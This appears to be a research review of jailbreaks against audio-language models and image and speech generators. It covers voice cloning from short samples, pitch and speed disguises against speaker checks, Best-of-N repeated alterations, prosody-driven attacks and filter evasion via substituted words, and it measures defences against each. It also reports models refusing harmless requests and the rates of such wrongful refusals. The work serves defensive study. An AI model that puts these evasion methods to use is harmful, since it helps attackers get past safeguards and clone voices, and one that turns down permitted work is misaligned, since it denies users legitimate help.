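# Cross-modal jailbreaks of audio and image generators, and how pitch and speed changes can lead to voice cloning

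## How audio and image generators work and where their checks sit

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI system to produce what its guardrails, or checks against forbidden use, ought to prevent. Most of the public discussion concerns text. Small changes to the wording or spelling of a request can get it past a language model's safeguards while leaving it easy for a person to read. Systems that generate speech, music and images have guardrails too, and users can alter recordings and photographs as well as sentences. An alteration counts as a perturbation if a person can still recognise what the altered input means or whose voice it contains. The question is whether a perturbation can make a guardrail fail to block forbidden use.

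Much of the concern about audio generators is over voice cloning, which means producing new speech or singing that sounds like a particular real person. Most listeners can still recognize a song and its singer when the recording is played slightly fast. Whether an automatic check still detects a match depends on what it measures and where it sits in the process.

### Two kinds of system

Audio-language models accept speech and answer in text or speech. A user can speak a request for forbidden instructions instead of typing it, and if the guardrail fails, the harm lies in the content of the answer. Generators produce audio or images. A text-to-speech model reads text aloud, a music model sings lyrics, and an image model draws or edits pictures. A generator's output can be harmful even when the words are innocent. "Please call me back on this number" would pass any text filter, but a scammer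 could use it for fraud by generating it in the cloned voice of the listener's daughter.

Results for one kind of system therefore do not automatically apply to the other. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) separates the two when it lists the settings in which audio needs checking, and adds a mixed case, the voice agent, where both incoming and outgoing speech matter. GPT-4o is one such mixed case. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports rare instances in testing in which the model imitated the user's voice without being asked. An audio-language model that produces speech needs some of the guardrails of a generator.

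### From a short sample to a cloned voice

Until a few years ago, copying a voice convincingly usually required clean studio recordings and extra training on the speaker. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, presented a Microsoft model called VALL-E that needs a three-second sample and no further training. It relies on a codec, a program that compresses sound into codes and turns the codes back into sound. The codec divides each second into 75 slices and describes every slice with eight codes, each chosen from 1,024 entries, so three seconds of speech become 225 × 8 = 1,800 codes. VALL-E receives these codes and the new text, spelled out as speech sounds, and predicts the codes that should follow. In symbols, the prediction is the code matrix C that maximises p(C | x, C̃), where x is the text and C̃ the coded sample.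 The result is the new text spoken in the sampled voice, because VALL-E continues the sample much as a language model continues a paragraph in the same style.

VALL-E learned voice cloning from 60,000 hours of English speech by more than 7,000 people. Wang and colleagues found that it also reproduces the emotion in the sample and the echo of the room. The model evidently does not separate the speaker's voice very cleanly from the rest of the recording, so altering the sample may well leave traces in the clone.

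Newer systems can also work from a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the voice. The model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) can use either an embedding or a sample with its transcript, which it continues as VALL-E does. Continuation better preserves the rhythm and melody of the speech. The embedding method needs no transcript, as *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) points out. The Qwen Team has released its models openly, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without going through a company's checks.

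Three seconds of reference audio is enough to start with, but it isn't ideal. *Alania-2* (2026) reports that a Turkish system had a similarity score of 0.56 with five seconds of reference audio and 0.64 to 0.67 with twenty to thirty seconds. With much longer references, the speech became unintelligible. These figures come from only four speakers, and other models may behave differently.

Voice cloning is also spreading to products built mainly for other purposes. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports that adding one small layer and training fairly briefly gave this ability to a model that generates video with sound. On 674 speaker-text pairs, the model's output matched the reference voices more closely than the output of five dedicated speech systems did. In music, Suno lets users record themselves or supply an existing file,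 and it extracts the vocal if there is backing music, according to its *Voices* help page. Image generators use a photograph in a similar way. The one described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) can transform input pictures, so a real face can be the starting point for a new scene.

### Four places for a check

A developer can check the prompt, the uploaded file or the finished output, and can also train the model to refuse. Each check is limited first by the input it receives.

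A prompt check examines only the text of a request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes one that uses a language model to screen each request before it reaches the image generator. This kind of check works when the request names a forbidden subject, but it is of little use when the forbidden part is a voice in an attached clip.

Upload screening checks a user's file before the generator uses it. For audio, the service must identify the voice or the source recording, which it cannot do from a transcript. It can search a database for an audio fingerprint, a compact description of a known recording, or compare speaker embeddings, which lie close together for recordings of the same voice. Suno also requires consent, according to *How to Use AI Voice Cloning in 2026*, and asks users to read a short phrase aloud. The system compares this reading with the uploaded vocal, according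 to Suno's *Voices FAQ*. A match suggests that the uploader and the singer are the same person, so this check doesn't require a list of famous voices. For images, OpenAI examines the picture and the instruction together, because a harmless photograph and a harmless-looking instruction can combine to produce a malicious edit.

Comparing voices is less exact than the word "voiceprint" implies. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) reviews evidence that similarity scores shift with the microphone, the transmission channel, background noise, the language and the years between two recordings. Even when nobody is trying to deceive it, a service must set its threshold loosely enough to allow for these shifts, or it will reject honest users.

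A model learns to refuse requests during training, and it can base a refusal on any of its input, including the earlier conversation. But *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) found that the model also declined harmless tasks, such as naming the genre of a piece of music. OpenAI (2025) measured the benefit and drawback of adding refusals to its 4o image generator, using conversations in which outside testers had tried to get round the safeguards. With checks on prompts and outputs alone, the system avoided forbidden images in 95.5% of cases. Adding the chat model's refusals raised this to 97.1%, but wrongful refusals of permitted requests rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. It is unclear what refusal would mean for a standalone text-to-speech model, which has no conversation in which to decline.

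An output check examines what the model has produced, so in principle it has the most information of any check. GPT-4o offers only preset voices, and a classifier compares the speech with the chosen voice during generation and blocks the output if they differ. OpenAI reports that this caught 100% of meaningful deviations in its internal tests. But the task is unusually easy because the permitted voices are few and known in advance. A cloning service lets customers supply their own voices, so it must identify forbidden voices in an open-ended set.

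Some unsafe images can get through even several layers of checks. On prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke forbidden pictures, the main model in ChatGPT Images 2.5 ended with a safe image in 77.0% of cases, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% would have reached the user as unsafe images. Because these rates come from a fixed set of prompts, they don't measure how likely a person is to succeed by repeatedly altering one request.

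Many audio checks transcribe the speech and then moderate the text, which discards the voice and any sound that is not a word. Kang and colleagues built a guardrail that examines the sound and the transcript separately and combines the results by rules, such as blocking a public figure's voice when it is paired with misinformation. On their own speech benchmark, it identified both the voice risk and the content risk correctly in 83.2% of cases, against 35.7% for Google's Gemini 3. That gap should be read with some caution, because they kept only unsafe examples that transcript moderation had missed, and on an outside set of audio jailbreaks the lead shrinks to 89.3% against 86.2%. Two of their figures are also inconsistent. For a test set of ElevenLabs voices, they report 89.0% for getting both labels right and 79.0% for the sound label alone, but the first figure cannot be higher than the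 second.

### Pitch, speed, tempo and timbre

Pitch is how high or low a voice sounds. It follows the fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal folds open and close. Timbre is the quality of sound that lets a listener tell two people apart when they sing the same note. In a voice, it depends largely on the formants, the frequency bands that the throat and mouth reinforce. *Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-based Suicide Risk Detection* (2025) includes separate methods for disguising a speaker, one that shifts the fundamental frequency and another that moves the formants. Tempo is the rate at which words or beats arrive. Changing the playback speed changes pitch, timbre and tempo together.

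Suppose that someone plays a recording r times as fast. Each vibration now takes 1/r of its former time, so every frequency f becomes r·f, and a recording of length T lasts T/r. Musicians count pitch in semitones, twelve to the octave, and an octave is a doubling of frequency. The shift in semitones is therefore:

12 · log₂(r)

When r = 2, the logarithm is 1, so the pitch rises by 12 semitones. A 120 Hz voice moves to 240 Hz, and a ten-second clip lasts five seconds. The formant frequencies also double, which is why sped-up speech sounds like a chipmunk. When r is below 1, the shift is negative, and the voice is lower and slower.

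Time-stretching changes only the duration of a recording. The software cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, moves them closer together or further apart, and blends them back together. Halving the ten-second clip this way also shortens it to five seconds, but the voice stays at 120 Hz. *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer* (2026) also distinguishes stretching from a plain change of speed, which alters both the timing and the spectrum. Pitch scaling usually means the opposite of stretching, changing the pitch while keeping the duration the same.

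Engineers who train speaker-recognition systems have treated a sped-up voice both as the same speaker and as a new one. *An Investigation on Speaker Augmentation for End-to-End Speaker Extraction* (2025) uses speed changes to create "pseudo-speakers", extra voices for the training data, because the change shifts pitch and formants but leaves the words alone. *Interpolating Speaker Identities in Embedding Space for Data Expansion* (2025) argues that such speech remains closely tied to the original person and creates no new identity. The disagreement matters for upload screening because a recogniser that has learned to label sped-up voices as new speakers could miss an altered recording as a result.

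### Changes that can be undone

Playing a recording r times as fast and then playing the result 1/r times as fast restores the original pitch and length. A change of speed mostly moves information about a voice to different frequencies and times, whereas heavy noise destroys it. A check may therefore fail to match the altered file even though the voice can still be recovered from it.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *When Automatic Voice Disguise Meets Automatic Speaker Verification*, measured how well pitch scaling hides a speaker's identity from an automatic check. They used the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system rejects the right speaker as often as it accepts a wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. Their check had a rate of about 2% on unaltered speech and 39% after pitch scaling. They then tried a range of possible reversals on each recording and kept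 the one that brought it closest to a known sample of the speaker. This lowered the rate to about 7%, which shows that most of the identity had survived the disguise.

These figures average small and large shifts, and the error rises steeply with the size of the shift. A change that listeners barely mind would therefore have a much smaller effect than the 39% average. Human listeners also did badly on a small set of 30 pairs. They were wrong half the time, and 13% of the time after the reversal. At that strength the disguise hides the speaker from people too, so it no longer fits the definition of a perturbation. Zheng and colleagues left tempo out of the experiment because, they say, it has little effect on speaker verification.

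Reversal is rarely perfect. Undoing an upward shift leaves gaps in the high frequencies, which the software has to fill with estimates. Li, Lin and Yang (2022) note in *PSVRF* that shifting a voice back distorts it a second time. Their method, which rebuilds the voice with a neural network and needs no sample for comparison, tends to miss very small shifts. These methods barely reverse some other alterations. When Zheng and colleagues tried to undo voice conversion, which re-renders speech in another person's voice, the error rate stayed near 44%.

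An alteration of this kind does not prove bad intent. *The Content Leash* (2026) develops one as a privacy tool that lets people share speech in a disguised voice and lets an authorised user restore the original. A service could also defend itself by reversing plausible alterations before it compares an upload with the voices it wants to block. This would make the check somewhat less accurate on legitimate uploads, because each attempted reversal gives a stranger's voice another chance to resemble a protected one. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found that their speaker check did worse on unaltered recordings with the restoration step than without it.

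## The Best-of-N study of small changes to text, images and speech

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts with altered requests improve an attacker's chance of getting past a guardrail. Their results are the source of the claim that small changes can defeat safeguards in text, images and speech alike. Their method sends a model the same forbidden request with a fresh random alteration each time, until the model complies or N attempts run out. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals and doesn't have to understand why one version works and another fails.

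### Design and results

For text, the researchers scrambled letters, mixed upper and lower case, and changed some characters. For images, they put the request in a picture as text and varied the lettering and background. For speech, people read the requests aloud, and the researchers changed the speed, pitch and volume of the recordings and added background sound. They tried to keep every version intelligible, so the changes count as perturbations.

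All three experiments used the same 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers reviewed every answer it flagged as a possible jailbreak. An answer counted as a success if it contained information relevant to the request, even if incomplete. That is a fairly low bar, although the researchers say most of the successful answers were comprehensive.

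The attack success rate is the share of forbidden requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. A rate of 89% means that about 141 of the 159 requests succeeded at least once, not that 89% of all attempts did.

| Model | Text, 10,000 attempts | Images, 7,200 attempts | Speech, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | not tested |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 88% | not tested |
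| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64% | 46% | 71% |

The speech figure for GPT-4o comes from its Realtime version, and the paper gives it as 72% in one place and 71% in another. Image attacks had the lowest success rate on every model in the table. Even with 7,200 attempts for both, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded for 87% of the text requests and 56% of the image requests. Speech attacks were not consistently less successful than text attacks, since on Gemini 1.5 Pro they succeeded more often.

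These models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them, so the rates are historical. In the version presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Hughes and colleagues add that the method also works against reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

### Single changes and repetition

A single attempt rarely worked. When Hughes and colleagues sent each request once in plain text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro with none. Individual alterations also generally failed against the image and speech models. The researchers looked for one audio attack that would work across many requests but did not find one.

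When the researchers resent a prompt that had worked, it produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for speech. They found no pattern linking particular alterations to particular requests. A model's answers vary partly by chance, and the attack succeeds by sampling many of them.

The alterations still matter, because repeating the plain request is much less effective. At 500 attempts, altered text succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as unaltered text on three leading models. For speech, the advantage was threefold on GPT-4o and almost fivefold on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the alterations make the model's answers more varied, so a rare harmful answer is more likely to appear. If so, pitch changes have no special effect on the guardrail, and any other small change to the input might work as well.

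### The power law

The success rate rose with the number of attempts in a regular way, which the researchers describe with a power law:

−ln(success rate) = a · N^(−b)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The left side is zero when every request succeeds, and it grows as the success rate falls. The constant a sets the left side's starting level, and b determines how quickly it shrinks as the number of attempts grows.

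For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on text was 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, so the left side, −ln(success rate), fell from 0.892 to 0.248. N rose a hundredfold, so 100^b = 0.892/0.248 ≈ 3.59, and b is about 0.28. Each tenfold rise in N then divides the left side by the square root of 3.59, or about 1.89. At 1,000 attempts the left side is 0.892/1.89 ≈ 0.47, which gives a success rate of e^(−0.47), or about 62%. At ten attempts it is 0.892 × 1.89 ≈ 1.69, which gives about 18%.

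If every attempt at every request had the same independent chance of success, that chance would have to be about 0.5% to break 41% of requests within 100 attempts and leave 59% unbroken. After 1,000 attempts, only 0.59^10 of requests, or about one in 200, would remain unbroken, so the success rate would be over 99%.

| Attempts | Measured on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Power law | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
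| 10 | not reported | 18% | 5% |
| 50 | 34% | 34% | 23% |
| 100 | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 62% | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 78% | almost 100% |

The gap between the last two columns shows that some requests are far harder to get through than others. Suppose half of the requests succeed once in 50 attempts on average and the other half once in 50,000. After 100 attempts, most of the easy requests and almost none of the hard ones have succeeded, for a total of about 43%. Another 900 attempts raise the total only to about 51%, because few easy requests remain.

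Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked this out in general, partly with the Best-of-N data. If one attempt at a given request succeeds with probability p, the chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. The average failure rate over many requests shrinks more slowly when enough of them have a p close to zero. They prove that a power law with exponent b requires the density of these probabilities to behave like p^(b−1) near zero. With b = 0.28, the density rises steeply as p approaches zero, so the set contains many very hard requests. They explain that Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was an exception because every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts. Without a group of very hard requests to slow the average, its success rate rose faster than a power law allows.

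The same requests were often hard for attackers on different models. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts needed, the rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8. The subject of a request evidently affects how firmly models refuse it, whichever company trained them.

It is less certain how far the curve can be extended. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the final success rates, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points, but they underestimated the rates for the weaker models. On the fitted curve, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 78% to 90% would take roughly 220,000 attempts. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that b grows slowly with N rather than staying constant, in which case the hard requests would take somewhat fewer attempts. He tested this with up to 10,000 attempts per request,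 but only on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly with random noise in the model's internal representation of the text. His model is a reason to distrust long extrapolations, but it does not provide a corrected figure for Claude.

### Limits on repeated attempts

If the attack succeeds mainly through repetition, a service can defend itself by limiting the number of attempts. On the Claude 3.5 Sonnet figures, cutting the attempts from 10,000 to 100 would lower the attack success rate from 78% to 41%, and a limit of ten would lower it to about 18%. Such a limit would mostly stop the harder requests, because the easy ones succeed early. On the Claude and GPT models, more than half of the text jailbreaks came within the first 100 attempts.

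Price alone does little to limit these attacks. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of 100 attempts on GPT-4o at about $9, which was enough for a 50% success rate. Providers that limit the number of attempts also have to count differently altered messages as attempts at the same request, which a program that looks for exact copies would miss. They also have to plan for attackers who combine small changes with other methods. When the researchers combined Best-of-N with another type of jailbreak on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they needed a few hundred attempts to match what had previously taken 6,000.

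Safety tests should count repeated attempts for the same reason. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The one that used simple text alterations did worse on a single attempt but overtook the other by the fifteenth, so a company that ranked them by their first attempt would have put them in the wrong order. Feng and colleagues also estimate the risk at 1,000 attempts from only 100 per request, by fitting a distribution to the differences in difficulty between requests. Their abstract reports an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against about 12 for a simpler estimate. A developer can therefore estimate the risk from repeated attempts reasonably well without running all 1,000.

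A second model can also screen each request before the main model answers it. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge several times whether a message was dangerous or looked like a jailbreak, and blocked the message if enough judgements were unfavourable. The screener stopped all 1,045 successful text prompts that the Best-of-N researchers published, and at least 99.8% of 1,000 successful prompts from a replication. It wrongly blocked at most one of 250 ordinary requests. The smaller of the two screening models missed two harmful requests in plain English, so strange spelling may have made the Best-of-N prompts easier to detect.

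Armstrong and colleagues estimate that the screener makes the attack about 500 times harder. At that rate, 10,000 attempts against a screened model would still be equivalent to about 20 against an unscreened one, and on the Claude 3.5 Sonnet curve, 20 attempts succeed on about a quarter of the requests. This calculation assumes that the screener's misses are spread evenly across requests. If they fall mainly on a few, the rest are much safer. The test cannot show how the misses are spread, because the successful prompts had been found against models without the screener, and nobody repeated one request until it got past both the screener and the target model.

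A high blocking rate on single attempts is therefore only weak evidence of protection against a persistent attacker. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tested this directly and found that the share of single attempts a defence stops does not predict how well it withstands repeated ones. In those tests, Best-of-N alone succeeded on at most 3.0% of requests against a defence that rewrites each request before the model answers. Formal guarantees can also fail to cover repeated attempts. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) provides a statistical certificate for a guardrail that judges requests, but the certificate does not cover an attacker who keeps submitting new versions.

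### Pitch, speed and tone in later tests

A later study, *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested 12 audio-language models with 246 harmful requests. The requests succeeded 17.0% of the time on average as text and 21.5% when an ordinary synthetic voice read them aloud. Trying 18 versions of each spoken request, with simple edits to speed, tone, intonation, volume, noise and accent, raised the average to 45.4%. Best-of-N, with 600 versions of each, reached 54.2%. An attack that optimises the request for the model was far more effective than random changes, reaching 96.2%.

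The speaker's identity made little difference on average. The average success rate stayed between 21.5% and 24.5% across male and female voices, three accents, several speech synthesisers and human recordings. Success rates on individual models varied much more. A British accent cut the rate on SALMONN from 38.6% to 19.1%, while all three accents raised it on Spirit LM from 27% to about 40%.

How the model was built mattered more than the voice. LLaMA-Omni complied with 9.6% of the typed requests and 58.9% of the spoken ones, whereas Qwen2-Audio complied with about 7% of both. Safety training on text evidently carries over to speech in some systems and hardly at all in others. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) found a similar difference with requests that already contained a jailbreak. On one set, speaking the requests instead of typing them raised the success rate from 44% to 58% on GPT-4o Realtime,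 but only from 86% to 89% on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Peng and colleagues tried five defences: three extra instructions to refuse harmful requests and two filters on the answer. The most effective defence against Best-of-N reduced the attack's success rate from 54.2% to 30.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary spoken questions by up to 6.3%. A successful Best-of-N attack took 57.7 attempts on average without a defence and between 88 and 118 under four of the defences. Those four defences therefore increased the effort to at most about twice the original, far less than the 500-fold estimate for text.

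In July 2026, Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, isolated the manner of speaking. Prosody is the melody, rhythm and loudness of speech. They kept the words of each request the same and had a synthetic voice deliver them in six ways. After they had removed faulty recordings, 95 requests remained. On Qwen2-Audio, with one attempt per request, the results were:

| Delivery | Requests that succeeded, out of 95 |
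|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 |
| Panicked | 38 |
| Angry | 35 |
| Fast | 32 |
| Commanding | 29 |
| Whispered | 28 |
| At least one of the six | 44 |

Unlike in the Best-of-N study, a single change often worked here, probably in part because of the model. On GPT-4o, all six versions together succeeded on 15 of the 95 requests (15.8%), compared with 2.1% for neutral speech alone. The change was also of a different kind, since a panicked voice is a coherent way of speaking, unlike a random mixture of edits.

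The experiment does not show how much of the effect comes from pitch and how much from speed. The panicked voice was higher and more variable than the neutral one, but also faster. The fast delivery is the closest to a test of tempo alone, and it raised the number of successes from 4 to 32. Yet the whispered and commanding deliveries were slower than neutral speech and nearly as effective. Qian and Li suggest, as one of several possible explanations, that safety training may have included little emotionally intense speech. The commanding delivery also used a different voice, but at least one of the other five deliveries still succeeded on 40 requests.

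Emotional delivery worked much better than emotional wording. Urgent or angry phrasing in a flat voice succeeded on 11 requests, while neutral wording delivered emotionally succeeded on 44. The 44 is the total across all six versions, so extra attempts may account for some of the difference, but panic alone reached 38 in one attempt. The effect also extended from synthetic to human speech. Three people each read 20 requests in a panicked tone, and 25 of the 60 recordings succeeded.

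Qian and Li also repeated Best-of-N with about 7,000 alterations. It succeeded on 41.0% of requests on Qwen2-Audio and 13.2% on GPT-4o, far below the 72% that Hughes and colleagues had reported for GPT-4o Realtime. Qian and Li used a stricter standard, under which two of three automatic judges had to call the answer harmful and it had to contain a substantial amount of harmful content. The requests and the version of GPT-4o also differed, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to the judging. But the judging clearly matters, because *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests included Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that counting every answer without refusal phrases as a success gives higher rates than having a language model judge the content.

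Defences that analyse how words are spoken, as well as the words themselves, look promising in a small trial. Qian and Li compared five defences on Qwen2-Audio. The defences lowered the success rate of the six-version attack from 46.3% to between 3.2% and 14.7%, and wrongly refused between 2.0% and 8.4% of 500 harmless emotional recordings. The strongest was Qian and Li's own, which combines the risk in the text, unusual prosody and signs of risk in the model's response. When attackers adapted to it, their success rate rose again to the low teens. Qian and Li call these results a pilot, and one version of their defence uses a model that also served as a judge.

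These speech tests all used models from 2025 or earlier, so they give no success rates for 2026 systems. They also tested audio-language models, not generators. GPT-4o Realtime can speak, but Hughes and colleagues judged only the text of its answers. The image experiments likewise tested whether a model would read a request in a picture and answer it in words. None of these studies showed a system cloning a voice. Changing the pitch or speed helped a forbidden request get through, whereas cloning a singer from an altered recording requires the altered voice to pass upload screening and still sound like the singer afterwards.

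## Altered requests to image and speech generators

The models in the Best-of-N study answered in words. Whether their weakness "transfers" to systems that produce images or sound depends partly on which of three meanings the word has. In the narrowest sense, the same altered request works on another system, so an attacker can prepare one request and use it in many places. In a looser sense, the same kind of change works, but each system needs its own altered request. In the loosest sense, two systems share an underlying weakness, but attackers may have to exploit it in quite different ways. A study can support one of these claims without supporting the others. For instance, two systems can share a weakness even if every request that works on one fails on the other.

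### SneakyPrompt

In May 2023, *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first automated attack on the filters of text-to-image models, using a learning program to search for ways past them. Earlier attempts had been largely manual. One added unrelated text to forbidden requests for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model. When Yang and colleagues tested this earlier attack, it got past Stable Diffusion's filter 23.5% of the time, and none of its prompts worked on OpenAI's DALL·E 2.

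SneakyPrompt replaced the blocked words in a request with other strings of characters, using the service's responses to guide the search. Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the altered request passed the filter and the picture showed much the same thing as the original request would have produced. Earlier attacks on text classifiers only had to get past the classifier, and they often lost the forbidden meaning.

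The method produced forbidden images on DALL·E 2 with the service's own filter switched on, and got past several open filters attached to Stable Diffusion. This supports the claim that the same kind of change works on different systems, but is weaker evidence that the same altered request works on them. Yang and colleagues note that reusing a successful prompt takes fewer resources and attracts less attention than searching for a new one. They warn, however, that a reused prompt may fail because image generators begin from random noise and give a different result each time.

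Later attacks often do better than SneakyPrompt, which is now mainly of historical interest. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark covering 14 types of forbidden picture, compared five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 behind a keyword filter. Its risk ratio, which measures how often risky content got through, was 0.02 for unaltered requests, 0.17 for SneakyPrompt and between 0.10 and 0.64 for the other four attacks. For pictures of political figures, the ratio was 0.02 without an attack and between 0.04 and 0.60 with one, so the weakest attack barely improved on the plain request.

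### A test on newer filters and generators

In *Mind the Gap* (August 2026), Li, Wang and Wang compared a new attack with SneakyPrompt and four other methods. They used 150 forbidden requests, 120 of them for adult content and the rest concerning violence, politics, racial discrimination and false depictions. They paired each of two prompt filters with three versions of Stable Diffusion to make six test systems. One filter was a small text classifier, and the other was ShieldGemma, which uses a language model to judge the request. Two automatic detectors examined the pictures, and an attack on a request counted as successful if at least one of four pictures was unsafe.

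The new method prepared its requests by altering words and phrasing, without sending anything to the target system. On average, 62.3% of its requests passed the filter. The attack success rate was 29.2% by one detector and 33.3% by the other, so about half of the requests that passed the filter led to an unsafe picture. About a third of SneakyPrompt's requests passed the filters, and between 5% and 21% of all its requests succeeded, depending on the system and the detector.

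The results with the weaker filter show that passing a filter is a poor measure of success. Of the 150 requests, 113 passed. According to the first detector, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced an unsafe picture for 75 of the original requests, and SDXL, a larger version, for only 28. The filter was the same for both, so the difference must come from the generator. SDXL either recovered less of the forbidden meaning or was less likely to draw it.

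Li and colleagues also tested a smaller sample of requests on GPT-image-2, a commercial OpenAI service whose moderation they could not inspect. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 45 requests. The table includes two other earlier attacks, DACA and MMA-Diffusion, for comparison.

| Attack on GPT-image-2 | Requests that passed | Unsafe picture, first detector | Unsafe picture, second detector |
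|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 93% | 2% | 13% |
| SneakyPrompt | 82% | 11% | 33% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 100% | 13% | 33% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 93% | 27% | 40% |

Every MMA-Diffusion request returned a picture, but most of the pictures were harmless. The two detectors' results differ so much that the exact rates are not very reliable. The new method's success rate is more than twice SneakyPrompt's according to the first detector, but only modestly higher according to the second.

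These results give some support to the narrowest kind of transfer, because Li and colleagues prepared the requests on public models and then used them on systems they had not consulted. But transfer was partial and depended on how they prepared the requests. When they optimised against a single type of filter, the requests worked well on that type and badly on the other. Optimising against both types at once gave more consistent results. An attack's success on one filter is also a weak guide to its success on another. MMA-Diffusion's requests, for example, passed the small classifier only 2.7% of the time, ShieldGemma 32% of the time and GPT-image-2 every time.

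### Why a filter can miss what the generator recovers

A prompt filter and an image generator process the same request for different purposes. The filter has to decide whether the request is allowed. The generator has to turn it into numbers that guide a picture, and it will do this with almost any string of characters. Li and colleagues argue that many successful attacks exploit this difference. They describe the ideal alteration with two conditions. Let x be the original request, x′ the altered one and c the forbidden subject. A_F measures how recognisable the subject is to the filter, and A_G how recognisable it is to the generator. Then:

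A_F(x′, c) ≪ A_F(x, c) and A_G(x′, c) ≈ A_G(x, c)

In words, the alteration makes the subject much harder for the filter to recognise and leaves it about as clear to the generator.

This can happen partly because the filter and the generator's text encoder split text differently. Some filters label an unfamiliar word "unknown" and discard its letters, while the text encoder in many image generators breaks the word into smaller fragments and keeps them, so some of the meaning may survive. Filters that use a language model can also represent a sentence differently from the encoder, because they respond to how the whole sentence fits together, while the encoder responds more to which words are present. *Exposing the Guardrails*, a study of DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, also found a mismatch between the language model that checked requests and the encoder that guided the picture.

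To illustrate the effect with a harmless example, Yang and colleagues added a filter to DALL·E 2 that blocked cats and dogs. They then replaced the animals' names with invented words and still obtained pictures of cats and dogs, because the encoder placed the invented words close enough to the real ones. A person cannot tell from an invented word what is being requested, so the change is a jailbreak but not a perturbation in the sense used for scrambled letters or a faster voice, which a reader or listener can still understand.

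The explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is modest. When Li and colleagues removed the two rules that selected alterations likely to affect the filter and the generator differently, the average success rate fell from 29.2% to 25.7% as measured by one detector and from 33.3% to 28.8% as measured by the other. The search still rewarded requests that looked safe to a filter and kept their meaning for the generator, so it could find the same gap without the rules. The rules therefore help somewhat, but the comparison does not show how much of the overall success depends on the gap.

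Because a prompt filter does not judge the finished picture, the obvious remedy is to check the picture as well. The six Stable Diffusion systems in the test had no such check. Li and colleagues scored the results with two detectors, and either one, used as a filter, would by definition have blocked every picture it counted as a success. They note that prompt filters remain common because they are convenient and use few resources. A service that checks only the finished picture uses computing power even on the pictures it blocks.

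### OpenAI's layered checks

The image generator that OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in March 2025 used all four kinds of check. The chat model could refuse a request, and OpenAI also screened the prompt, any uploaded image and the finished picture.

The chat model's refusals helped more against people trying to defeat the safeguards than in ordinary use. In tests by such people, the refusals reduced forbidden images but also caused many more wrongful refusals, mostly of requests involving violence, abuse or hate. For those requests, the share of safe outcomes rose from 91.4% to 95.2%, while wrongful refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. OpenAI permits violence in artistic and fictional settings, which makes it harder to decide which requests to refuse. On prompts meant to reflect ordinary use, safe outcomes rose only from 92.9% to 93.2%, and wrongful refusals from 0.4% to 0.7%.

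OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) measures the contribution of the individual checks. From 3,112 images generated with hostile prompts, an automatic grader identified 685 that broke the rules. OpenAI then asked which of these each check would have stopped:

| Check | Forbidden images caught, out of 685 |
|---|---|
| On the prompt | 529 (77.2%) |
| On the finished image | 598 (87.3%) |
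| Either of the two | 658 (96.1%) |
| Neither | 27 (3.9%) |

The image check was stronger than the prompt check, as the gap between filter and generator would suggest. The prompt check still caught 60 of the 87 images that the image check missed. If the two checks made mistakes independently, about 20 images would get past both (156 × 87 / 685 ≈ 19.8), but 27 did. Their mistakes therefore overlap somewhat more than chance would predict, but a second check that uses different information still catches most of what the first misses.

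The model's "thinking" mode, which reasons before it draws, produced fewer forbidden images before any checks were applied, at 464 out of 6,944 (6.7%) against 22.0% in the standard mode. The two checks together caught only 87.5% of those, so the final share of unsafe pictures was nearly the same in both modes, at a little under 1%. A developer that looked only at the checks' detection rate would wrongly conclude that thinking mode was less safe.

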